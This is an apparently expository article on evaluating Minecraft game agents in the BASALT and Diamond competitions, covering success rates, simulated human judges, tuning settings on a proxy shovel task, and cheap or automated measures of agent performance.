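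Success rates for each item also show where an agent gets stuck, while average reward shows only how well it scored overall. Kanervisto and colleagues plotted these rates for the top entries in 2021. The rate fell sharply at the wooden pickaxe in the research track, where participants could not hand-code behaviour, but not for the winner of the introductory track. An agent makes a wooden pickaxe only once per episode, after placing a crafting table and facing it, so it gets very little practice at this step.

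Developers can train on one reward and evaluate on another. Baker and colleagues gave their agent smaller rewards for items it had to gather in bulk and larger ones near the end of the sequence, and WinOrGoHome designed its own, more elaborate rewards. Agents trained on different rewards can still be compared by success rate, but not by training reward.

### Participation after the introductory track

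The idea of an easier track came from the Diamond competition, which added one in 2021. Submissions to the competition rose from 490 in 2020 to 1,190 in 2021, although the number of teams fell from 95 to 59. In the harder research track, the number of submissions scoring above zero stayed at 36. Kanervisto and colleagues credited the easier track with the extra activity and recommended that other competitions add one.

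BASALT did so in 2022, and its figures changed in a similar way:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 37 | 63 |
| Submissions | 271 | 504 |
| Submissions per team | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Teams reported above the baseline | 10 | 11 |

Milani and colleagues believe that the introductory track explains part of the increase in submissions. Since the number of stronger teams barely changed, they infer that the newcomers were mostly less experienced. A track for beginners should attract such teams, but their arrival is not evidence that the shovel task helped anyone build better agents for the real tasks.

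The last row is also less reliable than it looks. The 2022 leaderboard lists eleven teams, and only eight of them averaged above the behavioural cloning baseline. The row's figure may count teams that submitted something other than the baseline. The 2022 baseline was probably harder to beat than the 2021 one because it was built on VPT, which could already navigate a Minecraft world.

Besides the track, other changes that year could have brought in more teams. The organisers' launch post lists a new simulator, free pretrained models and new prizes for research contributions, on top of a $100,000 award for agents that matched people on at least three of the four tasks. Under the 2022 rules, an organiser also graded one recording of each submission from 1 to 5 during the competition, which gave teams some feedback on the real tasks. The published total does not separate shovel submissions from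 the rest. Submissions per team rose by only about a tenth, so most of the increase in submissions came from having more teams.

### How often agents find diamonds

Agents have become much better at finding diamonds, but the published rates come from very different conditions.

| Agent | Episodes with a diamond | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agents cited by Baker and colleagues | about 0.1% | 15 minutes, simplified controls |
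| X3 (2021) | 10% | 15 minutes, mostly hand-written behaviour |
| WinOrGoHome (2021) | 21% | 15 minutes, 20 hand-picked actions |
| VPT (2022) | almost 20% | 10 minutes, keyboard and mouse |
| Human contractors (2022) | 15% | 10 minutes, keyboard and mouse |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | 0.7% | trained on recordings only |
| Three mid-sized language models (2026) | 32–40% | one hour, high-level tools |
| Strongest language model in the same test (2026) | 72% | one hour, high-level tools |

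No agent found a diamond in the 2019 or 2020 Diamond competitions. Agents first succeeded in 2021, in the introductory track, where teams could write rules by hand and train for as long as they liked. In the research track, which allowed only eight million steps of practice (about 450 full episodes), the best average score was 76.97, less than the 99 points an agent would earn by always stopping at the stone pickaxe.

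In 2022, VPT matched people at mining diamonds with ordinary controls. The agent first learned from videos, then practised with reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or more than 20 years of continuous play. When Baker and colleagues started the same reinforcement learning from a randomly initialized agent, it never learned to collect logs reliably. Breaking off one log takes about 60 attack actions in a row, which random key presses almost never produce.

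A later agent, DreamerV3 (2023), found diamonds by reinforcement learning without any recordings of human play. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings and never practised in Minecraft itself. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a neural network on recorded play to predict what happens next in the game, then let the agent practise inside those predictions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find diamonds from recordings alone. Its success rate was 0.7%, compared with 20% for VPT, which had 1.3 million practice episodes in the game.

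The highest rates come from language models that call ready-made tools instead of pressing keys. One call can make the character walk to a given kind of block and mine it. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, with 50 runs per model under each condition and an hour of game time per run. When the tools could use only what the agent had seen or touched, three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs, and the strongest model did so in 72%. When the tools could also look up ore hidden behind rock, as the usual tools for such agents can, the same mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs.

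### Ranking agents on a nearly solved task

Given these results, agents with high-level tools may already be close to the maximum score on the shovel task, which could make it less useful for ranking methods. This is not yet a pressing problem for most BASALT developers, whose agents work from pixels with a keyboard and mouse, and whose starting baseline finds a diamond in about one episode in ten.

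Near the ceiling, a best-of-20 score can't distinguish agents because they all score 3,619. Success rates still can, but separating 90% from 95% takes about 430 episodes per agent. A developer can also make the same task harder by shortening the time limit or rewarding speed. Yi and colleagues reward speed by scoring how early an agent reaches each milestone as well as how far it gets. They also extend the sequence well beyond the diamond, to 22 milestones that end with opening a portal to the game's final region. Because they chose the milestone values themselves, they report the share of runs that reach each milestone alongside the score.

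Limiting training also makes the task harder, and the 2021 Diamond competition shows that this can change how teams rank. WinOrGoHome beat X3 in the introductory track, 645.55 to 442.38. In the research track, which limited practice and banned hand-written behaviour, X3 won by 76.97 to 22.97. The teams used different methods in the two tracks, so the rankings don't conflict. The introductory track rewarded knowledge of Minecraft and long training, while the research track rewarded learning quickly from little practice. The research track is probably more relevant to a developer who wants to use a method for house-building, where hand-written rules for mining diamonds are no use.

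Success rates taken from different papers are a much weaker basis for ranking agents. *VistaWise* (2025) compares its agent with seven others on nine steps leading to a diamond, but takes the other agents' results from earlier publications. In the tests by Yi and colleagues, each mid-sized model outperformed the strongest model when only the mid-sized model's tools could see hidden ore. A difference in tools can therefore outweigh a difference between agents, so a developer comparing two methods has to run both with the same controls, time limit and information.

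## Developing a method on the rewarded task

A developer who wants an agent that builds village houses can do most of the work on the shovel task. A sensible order is to get the code running, test the learning method with simulated judges, choose and freeze the settings, and only then train on houses. Only part of each step carries over to houses, and the developer has to redo the rest.

### Getting the code to run

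Getting the code to run can take more work than expected. In 2022 the KABasalt team planned to train VPT by imitation and then on a reward learned from human comparisons. According to Milani and colleagues, the team's main contribution was getting VPT to work with two standard code libraries, one for imitation and one for reinforcement learning. The team came last of the eleven ranked, although two advisers chose it for a research prize.

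On the shovel task, the developer can check new code against a known result. The baseline agent finds a diamond in about 10% of episodes, so if the developer loads it into the new code and runs 200 episodes, it should find a diamond in roughly 6% to 14% of them. A rate near zero points to a mistake in the code. Such a mistake is hard to spot on the house task, because an agent with a coding error and a badly trained one both fail to build a house.

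For the house-building task, the developer can reuse the code that loads the model, runs the game, saves videos and updates the agent. Any code that reads the agent's inventory has to be dropped, because the real tasks don't provide inventory data. The developer also has to test separately whether the agent presses ESCAPE when it has finished, since the shovel reward gives no points for that.

### Simulating the judge

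One common way to train an agent without a reward function is to learn one from human comparisons. The agent makes attempts, and a person watches pairs of short clips from them and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the clips people prefer. The agent then trains to earn a high score from the reward model and makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. For house-building, a person might have to compare thousands of pairs of clips before the developer knows whether the method works.

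In their 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues suggest testing such methods on a task that has a reward function, such as Treechop. The developer hides the reward from the agent and uses it only to answer the question "which attempt was better?" The program prefers attempt A to attempt B with probability

P(A preferred) = exp(bR(A)) / (exp(bR(A)) + exp(bR(B)))

Here R(A) is the total reward of attempt A, and b sets how reliably the simulated judge picks the higher-scoring attempt. Suppose A collected three logs and B collected one:

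- With b = 0.5, P = e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0.5) = 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65) = 73%.
- With b = 2, P = e^6 / (e^6 + e^2) = 403.4 / (403.4 + 7.4) = 98%.

When b is 0 the judge flips a coin, and as b grows it approaches a judge who never makes a mistake.

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, because the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−b(R(A) − R(B)))). The simulated judge therefore prefers 64 logs to 62 with the same probability as it prefers two logs to none. A person would find the second pair much easier to judge.

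This is a problem on the shovel task, where the rewards grow from 1 to 2,048. With b = 0.5, the judge is right 73% of the time when it compares an agent that made planks with one that only cut a log, but it almost never errs between an iron ingot and an iron pickaxe, which are 256 points apart. If the developer lowers b to 1/256 so that the judge picks the pickaxe 73% of the time, it picks planks over a log only 50.2% of the time. A simple fix is to use the number of different items obtained as R. With b = 1, an agent that is one item ahead then wins 73% of the time at every stage.

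The reward model learns with the same formula, using its own estimated scores in place of R. For each answer, training lowers −log P, where P is the probability the formula assigns to the clip the judge chose. Simulated feedback therefore favors the method, because the simulated judge's errors follow the pattern the method assumes.

### What simulated judges leave out

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to make the test stricter by adding some human faults to the simulated judge, one at a time.

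| Fault | What the simulated judge does |
|---|---|
| Noise | Answers by the formula above, with b = 1 |
| Slips | Reverses the correct answer 10% of the time |
| Ties | Answers "equal" when the two totals are close |
| Skipped questions | Gives no answer when neither clip shows enough reward |
| Short memory | Shrinks each reward by 10% for every step between it and the end of the clip |

Two learning algorithms, tested on two walking tasks and two robot manipulation tasks, did fairly well when the judge's answers were correct, including when it declared ties or skipped questions. On the harder tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, ties and skipped questions even led to better agents than perfect answers did. But both algorithms often did badly when some of the answers were wrong. A developer who tests only with a perfect judge would miss this weakness.

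The short-memory setting needs changing for Minecraft. At 20 steps per second, multiplying by 0.9 per step would leave a reward one second before the end of a clip with only 12% of its weight. Multiplying by 0.9965 instead halves the weight every ten seconds, which seems closer to how a person watches a video.

People also differ from simulated judges in ways that these faults don't cover. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), agents learned Atari games from 5,500 human answers per game. In most games they did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse, and they often matched agents trained on 40% fewer. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. The human results come from a single run per game, so the 40% figure is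 rough.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that human answers were clearly worse than simulated ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. One reason was that the judges, trying to help, favoured clips that seemed to be heading towards a good result, which taught the reward model the wrong goal. Human answers beat simulated ones in Beamrider, where the same habit probably helped. Simulated answers don't reflect this habit, so testing with them can't show whether a method copes with it.

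The developer should also limit the simulated judge to as many answers as people could realistically give. Under the 2022 rules, retraining a finalist's agents could use at most ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks, or two and a half hours per task if the team split the time evenly. At ten seconds per answer, that is 900 answers per task. If a human answer is worth 40% less than a simulated one, the method should work with about 540 simulated answers. A method that needs 5,000 would require more human feedback than the rules allow.

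The hidden reward is also useful for checking the reward model. In 2021 the team NotYourRL ran out of time to collect human answers on the BASALT tasks, so it generated them by rule. Demonstrations ranked above the agent's clips, the agent's clips ranked above random play, and later clips ranked above earlier ones. Shah and colleagues report that the reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agents, and the team left it out of its final entry. The team based its method mostly on the 2018 Atari work, in which automatic answers taken from demonstrations helped in three games that are hard to explore and made no significant difference in most others. On the shovel task, a developer can watch the true reward while the reward model trains. If the model's accuracy rises but the true reward stays flat, the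 answers don't contain enough information about the task.

A successful test shows that the cycle works, and the developer can reuse its code for houses. The reward model has learned to recognise mining and crafting, so the developer has to collect new answers about houses and train a new reward model.

### Choosing the settings

Most learning methods have a dozen or more hyperparameters, and a good method can fail if they are set badly. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) tested many random combinations on simulated robots. On Humanoid, in which a human-shaped body learns to move, the best combination scored 1.02, but 90% scored 0.06 or less and only 1% reached 0.79. A developer who tried 25 random combinations would have a 22% chance of finding one that scored at least 0.79.

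On a real task the developer can't see these scores. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, measured how much performance is lost as a result. They used nine simulated environments: five in which a body learns to move, and four in which the agent moves an object, opens a door, hammers a nail or turns a pen. In each, they trained three imitation algorithms with 100 random combinations of settings, five times per combination, for a total of more than 10,000 agents. To simulate a developer with a limited budget, they drew 25 of the 100 combinations, picked the best by a criterion that did not use the task's reward, and only then checked its reward. They repeated the draw 100 times. A score of 0 means random behaviour, and 1 means the average of the demonstrations.

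Some of their criteria were cheap measurements, meaning automatic numbers computed on the real task itself:

- how far the agent's actions differ from the demonstrator's in the same situations
- how far the situations the agent gets into differ from those in the demonstrations
- how unfamiliar the agent's situations look to a network trained on the demonstrations
- the reward that the imitation algorithm had itself learned

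The second worked best. When it was used to pick both the algorithm and the settings, the agents scored about as well as the demonstrator. The learned reward did poorly, probably because it changes during training, so its values can't be compared between runs.

The other approach was to choose the settings on a different environment, using that environment's reward. This is what a BASALT developer does with the shovel task. Hussenot and colleagues print the result for every pair of environments, and these are the averages:

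| Tested on | Settings chosen on | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial imitation | PWIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | The same task | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Manipulation | Another manipulation task | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Manipulation | A movement task | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Movement | The same task | 0.78 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Movement | Another movement task | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Movement | A manipulation task | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

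Adversarial imitation trains a classifier to distinguish the agent from the demonstrator and rewards the agent when the classifier misclassifies it as the demonstrator. PWIL rewards the agent for staying close to the demonstrator's situations and actions.

Settings from another task usually cost a good deal, and the averages hide some complete failures. Adversarial imitation with settings chosen on Hopper, a one-legged robot, scored 1.19 on Hopper and 0.02 on moving an object. Behavioural cloning depends less on its settings in the manipulation tasks, where settings from a movement task did as well as settings from another manipulation task. In the opposite direction they did badly. (Hussenot and colleagues state the reverse in their text, but their printed numbers run this way.)

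The difficulty of the proxy matters as well. Settings chosen on the hardest manipulation task, moving an object, gave the three algorithms average scores of 1.00, 0.97 and 0.79 on the three easier tasks, compared with 0.94, 0.84 and 0.56 for settings chosen on another easy task. Settings from the easy tasks did poorly on the hard one. This suggests the shovel task may be a poor proxy for house-building, which is probably harder for an agent that learns its behaviour. However, Hussenot and colleagues studied simulated robots with full information about their surroundings, so their results are only a rough guide to Minecraft, where the shovel and house tasks share a game, a set of controls and a pretrained model.

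Results improved steadily as Hussenot and colleagues chose settings on more environments, so a developer could add Treechop to the shovel task. The scores would need a common scale, or the shovel's thousands of points would outweigh Treechop's 64. Hussenot and colleagues subtracted the random agent's score and divided by the gap between the random agent and the demonstrations. However, settings chosen on every other task in the group did worse than settings chosen by comparing situations on the task itself. Hussenot and colleagues calculated that comparison from exact positions and speeds, but BASALT agents see only pixels, so a developer would first have to turn the images into suitable numbers.

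Some settings may also have to change between tasks. In the 2021 BASALT competition, the second-placed team, Obsidian, used the same algorithm on all four tasks but varied the network size, the training time and the length of the sequences the agent learned from. MakeWaterfall benefited most from longer sequences. If four tasks in the same game need different settings, tuning on the shovel task probably can't find them all.

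Two more recent robotics papers avoid the problem with ways to make choices on the target task without a reward. *DataMIL* (2025) uses a substitute measurement to choose which recordings a robot learns from. On four simulated tasks, the resulting robots succeeded only slightly less often than when the recordings were chosen using the success of trained robots. *RACE* (2026) proposes a way to choose between checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved during training, without running them. A developer can't use either method to find out whether settings rank in the same order on the shovel task and the house task. That requires a rank correlation between the two tasks and some human judging.

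### How the hidden reward flatters a method

According to Hussenot and colleagues, researchers commonly use the hidden reward to choose an imitation method's settings, as the study of two-armed robots did. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) reports that reward is also the most common basis for measuring results. On the manipulation tasks, all three algorithms looked much better when their settings were chosen by the hidden reward than by a measurement that was easy to compute. Some agents outscored their demonstrator. Hussenot and colleagues attribute this to choosing settings by the reward, since imitation alone does not train an agent to do better than its demonstrator.

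The same thing happens when researchers use the reward to decide when to stop training. *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues, 2022) compares a new method with three others on simulated robots. The researchers first chose each method's checkpoint using only numbers available during training, such as its loss, and then using the true reward. Without the reward, the two adversarial methods varied widely between runs, and the new method had its clearest advantage. With the reward, the new method was still competitive but stood out less. The researchers were testing their own method, with only three training runs per result, but the comparison shows that a ranking of methods can depend on how the checkpoint is chosen.

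A developer can be misled in a similar way on the shovel task, where using the reward is allowed. Suppose that 25 combinations of settings all produce agents that always make an iron pickaxe, find a diamond in 10% of episodes and turn it into a shovel. If the developer tests each agent for 20 episodes, the best-scoring agent will typically find five diamonds. It will seem to have a 25% success rate and an average score of about 1,300, although its true average is 854. Even with 200 episodes per agent, the highest measured success rate would be about 14%. The developer should therefore test the best-scoring agent again on new seeds and keep only the second score.

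### Does the proxy bring the reward back?

BASALT is meant for studying tasks without reward functions, so tuning a method on a reward can look like cheating. Hussenot and colleagues argue that researchers should choose a method's settings under the same conditions in which they will use it. They point out that if a reward were available, the researcher could train on it directly and would not need imitation.

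The rule covers only the reward of the task whose results the researcher reports. Hussenot and colleagues themselves list choosing settings on other, rewarded environments as one of two acceptable methods. Similarly, the BASALT organisers' 2021 proposal bans training rewards built from the game's internals on the real tasks but recommends the rewarded Diamond tasks for quick iteration. Some benchmarks for learning from fixed recordings also have researchers tune on a few environments and report results on the others.

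This reply is right about fairness, but a researcher who tunes on the shovel reward and then reports shovel scores as evidence of learning without a reward has still broken the rule. This is easy to do because, as Milani and colleagues note, researchers mostly use standard reinforcement learning benchmarks to test methods that learn from human feedback.

The reply also gets weaker as the proxy gets closer to the real task. A proxy that gave points for placing the right blocks beside a village path would probably produce better settings for house-building than the shovel task does. But it would be a partial reward function for house-building, so the developer would learn little about how well the method works without one.

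### Freezing the settings and training on houses

Before training on houses, the developer writes down the settings and stops changing them. Otherwise the developer will keep adjusting them after watching a few houses, and the final settings will reflect one person's impressions of a handful of videos. Some decisions can't be fixed this early, so the developer should also write down in advance how to make them.

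| Decision | What to do on the real task |
|---|---|
| Learning rate, batch size and similar settings | Keep the frozen values |
| Settings of the method used for comparison | Keep them, after giving it as much tuning as the new method |
| Network size and sequence length | Start from the frozen values and allow a few alternatives fixed in advance |
| Available actions | Add what the task needs, such as placing walls and doors |
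| Demonstrations, human answers and reward model | Start again |
| When to stop training | Choose again |

When to stop training is the least obvious choice. When Hussenot and colleagues stopped at the point that had worked best in other environments, the results were almost always worse than without early stopping. For houses, the developer can either fix the length of training in advance or rank the checkpoints using a measurement that is based on the demonstrations and takes little compute.

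Redoing these steps is less work if each training run is short. The 2022 team voggite, which finished third, ran VPT once over every demonstration, saved VPT's internal description of each frame, and trained a small, fast model on the saved descriptions. A developer can build and test this shortcut on the shovel task and then run it on the house demonstrations.

The developer can also do a full practice run on the shovel task. In the 2022 competition, the organisers retrained each finalist's agents for up to four days, or about a day per task. If the frozen method can't learn to make a shovel in a day with 540 simulated answers, there is little point in paying people to judge the houses it builds. If it can, the developer trains it and the comparison method once each on houses, then sends both to the judges.

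## Cheap measurements taken from the real task

After a developer has fixed the settings on the shovel task, quick measurements can help them make the remaining choices on the house task, such as when to stop training. These measurements have an advantage over the shovel score because they come from the house task itself. But they can't capture the whole task, because a program that did would be a reward function, which the house task lacks.

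### Counting what the agent does

The simplest measurements come from the log of keys and mouse clicks, which the software keeps anyway. Milani and colleagues computed three such measurements on the BASALT demonstrations.

| Measurement | What it stands in for | Value in human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | Difficulty, and a normal working pace | Averages of 60 seconds for the cave, 84 for the waterfall, 119 for the pen and 391 for the house |
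| Steps with a movement key pressed | Distance travelled | Most variable in FindCave |
| Right-clicks | Blocks placed | About 180 for the house, 20 to 40 for the waterfall and the pen |

These counts are good for detecting failure but are much weaker evidence of success. An agent that never presses a movement key has almost certainly not found a cave, and one that never right-clicks has not built a house. But an agent that spends six and a half minutes on a house, as people do, may have spent that time stacking dirt. Milani and colleagues say that matching the human average is "clearly not definitive".

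The stand-ins are also imprecise. An agent that walks into a wall presses a movement key without travelling anywhere. In Minecraft, a right-click can also open a gate, feed an animal or empty a bucket, and a right-click at the sky adds to the count without doing anything. The dataset's definition of success is another automatic check with a similar weakness. A demonstration counts as successful if the player ended the episode by hand instead of dying or running out of time. By this definition, 95% of the demonstrations succeed, and so would an agent that pressed ESCAPE on its first step.

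Milani and colleagues offer the counts as values to watch during training and warn against optimising them directly, because they are easy to exploit. An agent rewarded for right-clicks could learn to click at the air 180 times. Choosing the checkpoint, out of 50, whose right-clicks come closest to 180 is a milder version of the same mistake, since it also optimises the count and may favour an agent that clicks a lot for no reason.

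### Prediction error on held-out demonstrations

A developer can also keep some demonstrations out of training and measure the agent's prediction error on them. This takes one pass through the recordings and no new episodes, so the developer can repeat it for every checkpoint.

The weakness of this measurement is that it averages the error over all steps. *RACE*, the robotics paper on choosing between checkpoints, explains the problem with two imaginary robots, and the numbers here are made up to illustrate it. Suppose a demonstration has 100 steps. Robot A's error is 0.01 at every step except step 20, where it drops the cup it is carrying and its error is 1.0. Robot B has a harmless error of 0.05 at every step. The average error is about 0.02 for A and 0.05 for B, so A scores better even though it drops the cup.

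The 80 predictions after step 20 are also nearly useless, because the test keeps showing A the demonstrator's view, with the cup still in hand, when A would really be looking at a cup on the floor.

The RACE score corrects for both problems. It needs a set of successful recordings, called references, and works as follows:

1. At each moment in a reference, the agent predicts its next few actions. The program measures their distance δ from the recorded actions, separately for each kind of movement, such as shifting an arm and rotating it. It averages only the largest half of the differences, so that many small ones can't hide a brief large one.
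2. The program finds the most similar moments in the references and measures how much the recorded actions differ among them. A chosen percentile of those differences becomes the tolerance η. It is narrow where the recordings agree, as when placing an object, and wide where they vary, as when moving through empty space.
3. A distance within the tolerance scores 1. A larger one scores exp(−(δ/η − 1)), so an error of twice the tolerance scores 0.37. The program combines the kinds of movement into one score for the moment, giving more weight to the lowest.
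4. The program multiplies the scores together as it goes, so that one bad moment lowers everything after it.
5. It averages these running products over the recording, and then over all the references.

With a tolerance of 0.1, robot B scores 1 at every step and 1 overall. Robot A scores 1 at each of the first 19 steps, but its error at step 20 is ten times the tolerance and scores about 0.0001. Every later product stays near zero, so A scores 0.19 overall.

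The researchers tested the score on eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots. They trained ten robots per task, saved 12 checkpoints from each, and ran every checkpoint for 200 attempts to find its true success rate. They checked whether each measurement put the checkpoints in the right order. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed order.

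| References (10 successful recordings) | RACE | Training loss on the references | Squared error | Off-manifold norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out demonstrations | 0.83 | 0.52 | −0.22 | 0.60 |
| Attempts by another trained robot | 0.79 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.53 |
| The same, with noise added to the actions | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The off-manifold norm is a recent rival that measures how far a prediction lies from any blend of the expert's actions in similar situations. (In the published results for single tasks, RACE has identical figures for two of the eight tasks in the middle row, which may be a copying error.)

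The gap between 0.83 and 0.52 comes from two tasks. On held-out demonstrations, the loss ranked the checkpoints almost backwards for sorting cans (−0.89) and did badly for making coffee (−0.40). On the other six tasks it averaged 0.91, slightly better than RACE's 0.87. So the plain loss often works well, but a developer without a reward can't tell whether their task is an exception.

The RACE figures are also somewhat inflated because the researchers used different settings for each task. With the same settings for all tasks, the average correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.69. Someone developing an agent to build houses has no success rates to tune the settings on, so 0.69 is probably the fairer number. It is still far above the average correlation for the loss, which is about zero across the three kinds of reference.

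A separate test, the most direct evidence of what the score adds, used a robot that puts a lid on a box. The researchers disturbed its actions in two ways, choosing the amounts so that the average error rose equally. Small disturbances throughout the task lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points, while larger ones applied only as the robot lined up the lid lowered it by 40. Squared error changed by about 2.5% in both cases, but the RACE score fell by 1.4% in the first and by 53% in the second.

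*RACE* tests six tasks on real robots, with ten checkpoints per task and 30 attempts per checkpoint. Three tasks used a small model trained for the task. On these, the loss and the squared error ranked the checkpoints in nearly the reverse order of their success rates, while RACE's ranking agreed with them. The other three tasks used a large pretrained model, on which the older measurements did moderately well and RACE did better. With only 30 attempts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the ranking by success rate is itself approximate.

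The score only ranks checkpoints. It doesn't estimate how often an agent will succeed or measure whether it would recover from a mistake, so the researchers still recommend trying the chosen checkpoint on the robot. Using the score in Minecraft would take extra work because their calculations leave out on/off commands, such as closing the gripper, and most Minecraft inputs are on/off, including the click that pours the waterfall. The score may also be a poor fit for building houses, because two good players standing in the same spot can build different ones, which could widen the tolerance until almost any action passed.

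For coarser choices, the plain loss may be enough. *DataMIL*, the paper on choosing which recordings a robot learns from, uses the loss on held-out demonstrations of the target task in place of real attempts. The paper calls this loss a "noisy predictor" of performance. Yet on one simulated task, robots trained on the best tenth of the recordings, chosen this way, succeeded about seven times as often as robots trained on all of them. The pool mixed expert recordings with poor ones from many tasks, so the loss only had to separate clearly useful recordings from clearly useless ones, which differ much more than two neighbouring checkpoints do.

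### Scores from a learned reward model

A reward model also scores every attempt, but an accurate model's scores aren't necessarily useful. NotYourRL's reward model was more than 80% accurate, and the agents still did not visibly improve.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but may have contained too little information about the task. The team's rules always ranked human clips above the agent's, and a network can learn to tell a person from an early agent by how smoothly the camera moves, without learning what a waterfall is.

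A reward model can have high overall accuracy without having learned anything about the task. Suppose two thirds of the test pairs compare clips from different sources, and the model gets 97% of them right. If it guesses on the remaining third, which compare two of the agent's own clips, its overall accuracy is 0.67 × 97% + 0.33 × 50%, or about 81%. But this model can't help the agent improve, because it can't tell which of the agent's own attempts is better.

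The team's other rule, that later clips count as better than earlier ones, may have made this worse. It assumes that an episode improves over time, which is reasonable for a person building a house but much less so for an agent wandering around a village. The model could satisfy the rule by learning any visible sign that time has passed, such as the changing light. The team thought real human answers would probably help. A developer can check for the problem by measuring accuracy separately on pairs of the agent's own clips.

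A learned reward can be a useful measurement if the developer handles it carefully. In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots from one demonstration each. Their method trains a network to recognise whether one situation can directly follow another, and rewards the robot for reaching situations one step away from the demonstration. They wanted to use this reward to choose checkpoints without seeing the true reward.

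The raw total was misleading on three of the five robots, where it rose and then fell although the true reward did not follow that pattern. Hussenot and colleagues had met the same problem with learned rewards, which change during training. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided the robot's total by the total that the same network gave the demonstration, and this ratio tracked the true reward on all five robots. The fix is easy to copy, but their network received exact positions and speeds, and their robots had to repeat one movement well, whereas tasks in a house have no single correct demonstration to divide by.

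### Automated judges

A developer can also use a large pretrained model to judge how well the agent did, given the task description and a recording. An early Minecraft example is MineCLIP, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, trained on 640,000 short YouTube clips paired with what the players were saying. It scores how well 16 frames of play match a sentence such as "dig a hole". To decide whether an attempt succeeded, they averaged its scores, sorted the averages from all attempts into a high group and a low group, and counted the attempt as a success if its average was above the midpoint between the two group averages.

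They compared the verdicts with human labels using F1, which combines the share of claimed successes that are real with the share of real successes the judge finds. A perfect judge scores 100. MineCLIP scored between 97 and 100 on four simple tasks, such as finding an ocean or laying a carpet, but its two versions scored 64 and 37 on "build a house". A judge that called every video a success would score 67 on a set that was half successes, so MineCLIP was close to useless on houses.

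A second difficulty arises when agents train on the judge's score. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) compares agents trained to dig holes with MineCLIP's reward to agents trained with a rival model's reward. The MineCLIP-trained agents got higher MineCLIP scores, which would be expected even if they dug worse holes. A developer who trains agents on one judge's score therefore needs a different judge to evaluate them.

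Later judges are general vision-language models, which take both images and text. *MCU* uses GPT-4o, which first writes scoring criteria for the task under six headings: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, noticing errors and creativity. It then looks at one frame in every 30 and gives a score from 0 to 1 under each heading, with evidence from the video. This amounts to one image every 1.5 seconds, or up to 480 images for a video of BASALT's house-building task.

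Twenty expert players supplied the human judgements. On 236 pairs of attempts, GPT-4o averaged an F1 of 84 at picking the better attempt, and MineCLIP averaged 35. GPT-4o scored 85 on building tasks but only 62 on crafting, where small details matter. The benchmark's headline figure of 91.5% is an average over the six headings, and the figure for progress alone is 84. The 236 pairs exclude every case where the players saw a tie or thought both attempts were bad. In BASALT, judges called 28% to 44% of comparisons draws, so a model judging there would face many harder pairs.

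The scores for single attempts give a fairer comparison. GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.78 for progress and 0.63 for creativity. People's scores correlated with each other at 0.83 and 0.69, so GPT-4o agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other. It also cost about one-eighth as much. At that ratio, the BASALT comparison that costs $1,300 to $1,700 with human judges would cost roughly $160 to $210.

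Some judges are much cheaper than that. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model that decides from ten video frames whether a robot completed its task. Computing costs about 19 cents per 1,000 verdicts, not counting the cost of preparing the videos. On 268 new attempts by one type of robot arm, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

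Accuracy on one robot may not carry over to others. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 other models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources, and the best reached 77%. The five models built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general model except the smallest. Models did well when the outcome was visible from which object had moved, but they were close to guessing when it depended on whether two parts had made contact. None exceeded 60% on assembly tasks. A similar problem probably arises in BASALT with animal pens, where one missing fence block changes only a few pixels but decides whether the animals escape.

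Navasardyan and colleagues also found that judges tend to call an unclear attempt a success, and that more reasoning did not fix this. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised the best judge's accuracy by about two points. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 had the opposite bias. It agreed with human labels on 78 of 100 robot clips, but it recognised only 66% of the successes, compared with 90% of the failures.

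Errors like these shrink the measured difference between agents. With *OSCAR*'s error rates, an agent that truly succeeds in 40% of attempts would appear to succeed in 0.66 × 40% + 0.10 × 60%, or 32%, and one that succeeds in 50% would appear to succeed in 38%. The better agent still scores higher, but the gap falls from ten points to about six, so the developer needs roughly three times as many episodes to detect it. The extra episodes are affordable when a verdict costs a fraction of a cent.

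Running more episodes doesn't help if the judge favours one agent's style. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a robot model called Octo got a much higher automated score than its rivals in one set of simulated tasks. Octo had lowered its arm onto the workbench, and the target object happened to be in the way. The rivals moved around more and failed. The judge didn't exactly misread the video, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that Octo was more capable.

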